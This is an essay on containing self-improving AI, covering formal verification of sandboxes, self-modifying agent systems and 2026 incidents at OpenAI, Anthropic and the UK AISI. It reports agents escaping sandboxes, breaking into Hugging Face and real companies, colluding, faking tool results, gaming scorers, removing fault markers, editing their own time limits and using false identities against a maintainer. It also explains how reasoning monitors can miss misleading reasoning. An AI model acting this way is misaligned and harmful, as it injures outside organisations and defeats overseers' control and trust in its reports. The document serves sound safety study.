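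AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software turned the existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no permitted input could make the program fail. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

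People do not have to read all 180 million lines to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. This partly solves the problem of similar models sharing blind spots, because the checker does not depend on a model's judgment.

Other projects have extended the method to more widely used machines. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for AArch64. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, a processor design that is much more common than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's work but harder to model. Both proofs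 apply to the machine code that runs, so they do not require trust in the compiler. They make a proof that a sandbox can hold an AI look more practical than it did when seL4 was the main example, although neither project set out to prove that.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the hardware. If a real processor departs from the model, because of a design flaw or a memory cell that changes value under heavy use, the program may do something the proof rules out. The seL4 proofs also do not cover timing channels, so they do not rule out all of Lampson's covert channels. Training a large model also involves graphics processors, whose drivers and firmware the kernel's proof does not cover.

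A kernel's verification also does not cover the people who use it. A verified kernel enforces the permissions it is given, including a network connection that a researcher grants by mistake. It does not check the content that passes through an authorised channel, so it cannot prevent a persuasive answer from reaching a gatekeeper or a harmful successor from leaving with the laboratory's approval.

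The specification may also be wrong or too narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. The proofs establish that the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. A program that copied a model's weights to a stranger's server could satisfy that specification. The proofs also wouldn't cover a file of a billion 16-bit weights as input, because it would be about 30 times the size limit.

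In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. The Signal project's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker takes as given and people may still have to examine. An AI agent wrote specifications for the project under human guidance, and the system accepted proofs only against the approved version. Without that approval, an AI could give a valid proof that a flawed container meets an equally flawed specification.

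## How the limits have held in real experiments

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are very hard to find for practical software, so later experimenters have used test scores to help decide which changes to keep.

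### Programs that rewrite their own code

| System | What it improves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | A short program that improves other programs, including itself | The language model and the measure of success |
| AI Scientist (2024) | Code for machine-learning experiments | The language model and the sequence of research steps |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | A coding agent's own code | The language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for storing and choosing agents |
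| Metaⁿ (2026) | Layers of problem-solving code | The operation that produces each layer |
| Dream-RSI (2026) | The policy for choosing what to explore | The underlying coding agent |

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) started with a program that asks a language model for several improved versions of some code and returns the best one. They then gave the program its own code to improve. The language model never changed, so they did not regard this as full recursive self-improvement.

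Zelikman and colleagues also checked the text of generated programs for signs that the code would avoid its sandbox. They found such signs in 0.42% of 10,000 programs written by GPT-4, compared with 0.12% for the weaker GPT-3.5, and a warning about the risk did not lower either rate. They ran none of the programs, and a suspicious line might never have executed. But at GPT-4's rate, a search that generated 1,000 programs would have a 98.5% chance of producing at least one with such a line. The code under test could change the sandbox setting, which the container requirements of Babcock and colleagues would not allow.

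In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, its code kept starting new copies of itself until a person intervened. Sakana AI reported both events and recommended stricter sandboxing, because the released software had very little. No harm followed, but the time limit failed because the system could edit it.

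*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system with stronger protection. A coding agent edits its own code, and the new version attempts benchmark tasks. An archive keeps many working versions, not just the best one, because successive changes to a mediocre agent can produce a good one. In each round, the system selects agents from the archive to modify themselves, but they cannot change the archive or the selection rules. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

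Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, limited each execution's time, and kept a record of every modification for people to review. They needed the record when they asked the system to reduce a common fault, in which an agent reports using a tool that it has not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the fault, although its instructions forbade this. It had stayed inside the sandbox, but its score was false. Singh and colleagues call this kind of failure evidentiary corruption.

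Later systems mostly search more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants is likely to do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but in practice the system has to estimate it. This is a problem for an ability tripwire that tests only the current version, because an agent that scores below the alarm level could have descendants that score far above it.

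*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) pools the code changes, logs and results of several agents so that each can learn from the others. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems usually based each change on one agent's recent failure. Sharing lets agents learn more from each round of tests, but a trick that inflates scores could spread in the same way as a real improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to evolve continuously as it runs. The agent rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task, which leaves no natural pause for testing the new version.

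*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that Metaⁿ and Dream-RSI keep more of the system fixed. All of these systems change the code around a model but not its weights, so they belong to the most modest kind of self-improvement. In 2026, experiments that measured how well models could hack were much harder tests of containment.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

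In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of some of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

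OpenAI had several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down for rebuilding |
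| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in and stop the tests |

OpenAI took about nine days to recognise its part in the break-in, and did so only after the victim announced it. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about before restarting the tests on July 7. But the people in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were working together, and within a day the agents found another way out.

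OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system, in which AI reads the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff also needed a rule that made them stop, since the alert of June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also requires virtual machines for high-risk code and two independent layers of network isolation, and it has stopped all training and use of the research model.

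Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

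Many of the participating agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that within four hours they had found a general way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They kept working because they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never installed that check. Much of the agents' effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into deceiving the scorer, which would probably have accepted their answers anyway.

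OpenAI describes the break-in as a search for solutions. If that is right, keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the reason for such a break-in. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. In that case, agents may target any automatic scorer, including the ones that choose between versions in a self-improvement experiment.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others. Incentive methods that depend on each agent pursuing only its own reward would do little to prevent this.

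The agents also tried to falsify the record. The investigators found tool results faked by an agent in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts. These were all small and obvious trials, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts. OpenAI likewise found no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards.

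### Anthropic's tests and outside organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported on 141,006 test runs and identified six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

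Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

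The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them on July 23 and 24. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task before it broke into outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

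An intrusion carried out by one of Anthropic's models went unnoticed by the company for seven months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that can block an action, end the task and alert a person.

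Anthropic also asked its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should now forbid the model to use the internet rather than only state that it has no access. A model that was told it has no connection but finds one may conclude that the connection is part of the simulation, whereas a direct prohibition still applies if the network settings are wrong.

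### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to let them download tools, so the case did not involve an escape. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

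In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The agents did not try to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems.

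The activity took place between July 25 and 28. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, and staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. That was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, although the alert came from general network monitoring rather than monitoring of the test itself. AISI tightened its internet access and monitoring before it resumed testing, and it also introduced checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

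### Faulty tests or persistent models

All three organisations had made mistakes setting up their tests. Anthropic's environments had a connection that should not have existed. AISI gave some agents faulty instructions that led them to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model that OpenAI tried. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

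One reading, which Anthropic took in July, is that the evaluators were mainly to blame. It called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they repeatedly stated this in their reasoning.

Anthropic (2026) revised this view in a later assessment and admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with changed evidence. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 given the same tool results without the preceding transcript were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted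 evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

In similar reruns, the research model that had stopped by itself usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

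AISI's runs also suggest that some models break the rules more often than others. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. All of them had internet access, so the test conditions alone do not explain the gap. The comparison is rough, because some agents reused accounts and files left by earlier ones, and the other models may have been inclined to break the rules but lacked the skill. In some runs, an agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

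OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange the longer they were allowed to reason. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted, and it fits most of the evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found agents pursuing a goal unrelated to their assigned task.

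The setup determined whether an agent's actions could reach anyone, and the model's persistence made the agent more likely to take those actions. Faulty training environments can also create that persistence. OpenAI sometimes gave its models tasks that they could not complete as intended, and training rewarded them for getting around the obstacle. Over part of one training run, the models probed their surroundings increasingly often.

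Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to that degree, which is good evidence that rewarded cheating can cause such behaviour. However, rewarded cheating does not fully explain Anthropic's own incidents. The company found biased reasoning in some of its training runs, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company identified no single root cause.

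The incidents provide less evidence of how strong containers are, because only OpenAI's agents overcame barriers. Anthropic's models went through an open connection, and AISI's had permission to use the internet.

### Newer models in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic now tests its models in sandboxes that it has deliberately weakened. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives a model a routine task and places something useful just outside the sandbox. This is closer to everyday work than a hacking test, because nobody asks the model to attack anything. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios, but misbehaved afterwards far less often than earlier models did.

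Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). According to the security news site Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 months earlier. The rate for Opus 5.5 was 3.3%.

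These percentages count how often the model used something from outside, so they are not necessarily rates of leaving the sandbox. They also come from situations designed to tempt the model, so they probably overstate how often it would do this in a well-built container. But Mythos 5.2 often considers that it may be in a test, and it could behave differently when it does not. A rate of 3.1% in such scenarios could still add up to many cases, since a self-improvement search may run thousands of trials.

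In O'Rahilly and Kaviani's tests, simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. The measures they examined include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses. OpenAI similarly found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and software that its customers get. Clear rules are therefore useful and easy to add, but they work only if the model follows them, so they can supplement a container but not replace it.

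Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning can fail when that reasoning is misleading. When Anthropic checked whether its new safeguards would have caught the earlier incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen did so reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI estimates that its own monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the incident in which agents wrote openly about cheating. That may be right, but it would be risky to expect the same warning when a model's reasoning sounds innocent.

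Even later models sometimes exploit real weaknesses in their limits. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Where self-improvement comes in

None of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI happened in a self-improvement experiment. The final attacks came from models with fixed weights, and nobody had asked them to improve themselves or design a successor. The models were trying to hack and lacked their usual safeguards, so their failure rates cannot be applied to an agent improving its own code for a programming benchmark. But an agent doing AI research may also lack some of those safeguards, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, research workloads often run without the protections it uses for customers.

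OpenAI's case involves one part of recursive self-improvement, making a new model. The agents first left messages for one another and got around the network restrictions during training runs in May. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while those routes were open. After OpenAI closed them, agents using that model found a new way to exchange messages. People were running the training, so this was not an AI building its successor. But a leak during training can be worse than a leak during a test, because training may reward the model for using it, in which case every later copy inherits the tendency.

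Agents also passed material to other agents without any training. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared service and used it to regain control of that service. AISI's agents also picked up what others had left. Secure resets and test isolation are meant to prevent this. Without them, a version that researchers had rejected in a self-improvement experiment could influence its replacements through whatever it left behind.

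People can also fall behind as the work speeds up. Anthropic writes that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. The freeze was possible because people still decided when training went ahead, which they would not do in a closed loop.

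## When the controls are adequate for self-improvement experiments

Anthropic's month-long freeze let its reviewers catch up, but there is no agreed standard for what should be in place before a self-improvement experiment goes ahead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an attempt to write one. At an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were concrete, such as reducing the world's cyber vulnerabilities. Others were very broad, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity, or an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe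 with space probes.

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks the conditions varied so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes. Self-improvement might fizzle out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites critics such as François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or other basic constraints to prevent a rapid takeoff. Self-improvement might also produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people cannot follow. Better cybersecurity would help against AI that acts mainly through computers but do little about AI that nobody understands.

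An individual experiment may need much less containment than recursive self-improvement as a whole, especially if nobody will use what it produces. People who disagree about whether containment is adequate often have different experiments in mind.

### Matching the container to the system

According to Babcock and colleagues, whether the controls are adequate depends on how capable the system is. Their 2017 guidelines give examples of light, medium and heavy containment and suggest when each is appropriate.

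| Class | Cost to the research | Examples | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much trouble as using a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Projects that don't expect a human-level system but might be surprised by one |
| Medium | Noticeably slower or more awkward work | Live outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware, stopping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs | Systems that might be at human level |
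| Heavy | Severe limits on speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, computation under encryption, a very remote data center | Superintelligence |

They doubted that light containment would suffice once a system had shown self-improvement, but this did not imply that medium containment would. Read literally, the doubt has applied since at least 2025, when the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its own benchmark scores inside a sandbox with time limits. Its developers reported no escape. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 were not trying to improve themselves, but they were very good at hacking. Skill at finding security flaws therefore seems a better guide to how much containment an experiment needs than self-improvement alone. Self-improvement matters because it may raise that skill during the run.

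Controls are classed by how burdensome they are to use, so a control can also change class without becoming stronger or weaker. For example, if AI makes it routine to prove that a kernel isolates programs, proven isolation could become light containment.

Researchers have to judge which class they need, and may judge wrongly. Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology was the main contact for a 2026 workshop on RSI at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhuge told the publication Foom that the organisers thought RSI was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods, but agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer. Most work in the field may indeed be at an early stage. However, a team that expects modest results will choose light containment, which will be inadequate if the results are not modest.

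### Two problems that self-improvement adds

A container that is strong enough at the start of a run may be too weak by the end. Suppose it can hold a system up to *m* times as capable as the first version, and capability doubles every *T* months. The margin then lasts for

*T* × log₂ *m* months

An eightfold margin lasts almost 11 months if capability doubles every 3.6 months, the rate at which METR found time horizons growing, and six weeks if capability doubles every two weeks. These figures are only illustrative, because the relevant capability is skill at escaping, and nobody can yet say how much more skilled a system would have to become to defeat a given container. But if capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, making the container twice as strong adds only one doubling time to the margin. Operators may gain more by ending the run early.

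Evidence of safety also goes out of date when the loop replaces the version that researchers tested. Operators who test every version can still miss a gradual decline if they compare each one only with its parent. If they accept any change that lowers a safety score by at most 1%, every version could pass while the score falls to 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45% of its starting value over 80 rounds, the number that the Darwin Gödel Machine ran.

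A fixed standard prevents this slide. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop that improves a system's safety and checks each update against a fixed "Pareto gate", a rule that normally rejects a change that makes any measured quality worse. But running 80 rounds against the same tests gives the loop 80 chances to raise the score without improving the system. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did this by removing the markers that revealed its fault. The operators therefore also need tests that the loop never uses to choose between versions.

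A model's faults may grow in its successors as well as persist. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as the models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, treats this as a substantive concern because a model that trains on its own judgments can amplify its own biases, an effect researchers have already observed on a small scale. According to the survey, the literature still lacks methods to demonstrate that a training loop is *not* improving itself past a threshold. Operators who see no dangerous improvement therefore cannot show that none occurred.

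### What the borrowed time is for

Bostrom called capability control "a temporary and auxiliary measure" at best. Unless people intend to keep a superintelligence contained forever, they will eventually have to get its motivation right. Babcock and colleagues, who also saw containment as temporary, wanted to use it to develop and test two properties that are more durable. One is value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and acts on it. The other is corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them.

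On this view, how adequate a container is depends on what researchers achieve before it fails. Self-improvement can prevent them from achieving anything. If researchers need two months to test whether a version is corrigible, and the loop replaces it every month, each version is out of date before they finish testing it. To finish in time, they have to pause the loop, which interrupts the improvement they set out to study. They also have to check whether the next version is still corrigible. The argument that containment gives researchers time therefore supports experiments that people can pause much more strongly than it supports a loop that runs continuously.

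AI might speed up safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when there is a clear score, but weaker evidence when the hard part is knowing what to measure.

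Conitzer doubts that people could hand all alignment research over to AI. If they did, building that AI would be their last alignment work, and they would have to get it right without its help. He would prefer an automated process to none if RSI goes ahead anyway, but he calls relying on one a "Hail Mary" approach.

### Small steps and bounded tasks

Other writers would limit each step of the improvement. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a "safe-AI scaffolding strategy" (scaffolding here means a temporary support, as on a building site, not the code around a model). Developers would begin with limited systems and prove mathematically that these stay within set bounds, such as running only on certain hardware and using only certain resources. Those systems would then help design and check more powerful ones, so that developers could have high confidence in safety at every stage.

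Omohundro's strategy assumes that people can prove the properties they care about. They increasingly can for a kernel or a software library, but not for the behaviour of a large neural network. For now, developers could follow the strategy for the container and the resource limits, but would have to rely on tests for the AI inside.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how AI technology could improve recursively without a self-improving agent. Developers can divide AI research into tasks, such as proposing a design, writing code, running an experiment and comparing results, and give each task to a separate system with a narrow goal, a fixed budget and a deadline. Better tools would still help produce the next tools, but no single system would rewrite itself or pursue improvement as a long-term goal.

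Much published self-improvement research is already bounded to some degree. *ReSI* cites surveys that distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed external evaluator judges every change, from open-ended loops that also change the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine counts as bounded because its agents could not edit the benchmarks or selection rules. Anthropic's supervision experiment was also bounded, since people set the problem and the rubric. The agents did useful work within those limits, which is evidence against the objection that bounded research is too restricted to be worthwhile.

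Still, agents with separate, bounded tasks can end up working together, as many did on the attack in OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026. Drexler's division of labour reduces the risk only if the container keeps the systems apart. Developers also have a commercial reason to lengthen the tasks and remove the people between them, because every handover to a person slows the work.

A handover also provides little control if the person cannot judge the work. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar decision, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for a successor.

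*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes stopping work that the people responsible for it cannot explain. An independent auditor would pick a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the team without letting them consult AI. Together, the team members would have to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and be familiar with the findings. If they failed, development of that contribution and any release that depended on it would halt until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its authority to release anything.

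Auditors would check only a sample of contributions. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 contributions, its staff fail to understand 20% of them, and auditors examine 20. The auditors have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding at least one failure, so they would almost certainly discover a general loss of understanding. But they have only a 2% chance of examining any particular dangerous change. Bodkin and colleagues also do not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. A team could therefore pass the audit without understanding why a successor model behaves as it does.

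### A model that is meant to leave the box

Even perfect containment during an experiment doesn't limit what a model can do after release. If a successor model spends two weeks in a container and then a year in use, it has been contained for less than 4% of that time. Tests run inside the container do inform the decision to release the model, but they have to support a claim about how it will behave outside, with real users and permissions. That is a much stronger claim than that the experiment did no harm.

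Containment also doesn't restrain a rival who doesn't use it. Babcock and colleagues thought heavy containment would be out of the question in a race because anyone who used it would fall behind. They expected responsible researchers to accept controls that raised costs by less than an order of magnitude. A control that is strong enough in theory may therefore fail in practice because the developers who most need it can't use it and stay competitive.

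Conitzer models the competition as a game in which two developers each decide whether to start RSI. A developer who starts gains 1, and each start causes expected damage of *r* to both developers. If the damage from two starts adds up, starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does.

| Damage *r* | Payoff to each if neither starts | Payoff to each if both start | What self-interested developers do |
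|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | 0 | −1/2 | Both start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | 0 | −2 | Neither starts |

The middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each developer does better by starting but both would prefer that neither started. It occurs whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

A partial improvement in safety can be harmful if it mainly encourages people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. With these payoffs, if better controls halve the damage *r* from 3/2 to 3/4, both developers now start, and each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. Controls that brought *r* below 1/2 would benefit both.

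The game changes if the second developer to start adds no further damage, for instance because one disaster would already ruin everything. With *r* at 3/2, each developer then prefers to hold back if the other does, but to start if the other starts. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well do so too. The common argument that a rival will build the technology regardless follows the same reasoning, and it is weaker than it sounds because both neighbours could agree not to light candles. Conitzer suspects that AI developers may have drifted into the worse outcome because they were used to going ahead when the risks were smaller.

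The model gives both developers the same known value of *r*. Real developers disagree about it, and the one with the lowest estimate has the strongest reason to start. Evidence about the risk could therefore matter as much as containment, provided that rivals see and believe it.

### Whether to wait

Some people conclude that the experiments should not go ahead until countries have agreed on rules. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress before AI could automate AI research. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between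 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

These numbers are reasonably consistent with each other. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group could train a modest model but would struggle to reach the prohibited level. The limit is also strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as it allows.

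Better algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on training compute. If training efficiency tripled every year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 10²⁶ today. If it grew tenfold a year, this would take two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. This restriction matters for self-improvement experiments because an agent that rewrites its scaffold around an existing model needs no training run, so a limit on training would not affect it. Inspectors would probably find such an experiment harder to detect than a large data center.

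A halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years. They accept that the political will does not yet exist, and that an agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction justifies those drawbacks. Readers who think the chance is far lower, or who expect containment to reduce it greatly, will weigh the drawbacks differently.

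In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic asks for preparations that would give the world the option of slowing or pausing AI development, not for an immediate halt. It expects that it would slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic says that one company could pause at once, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

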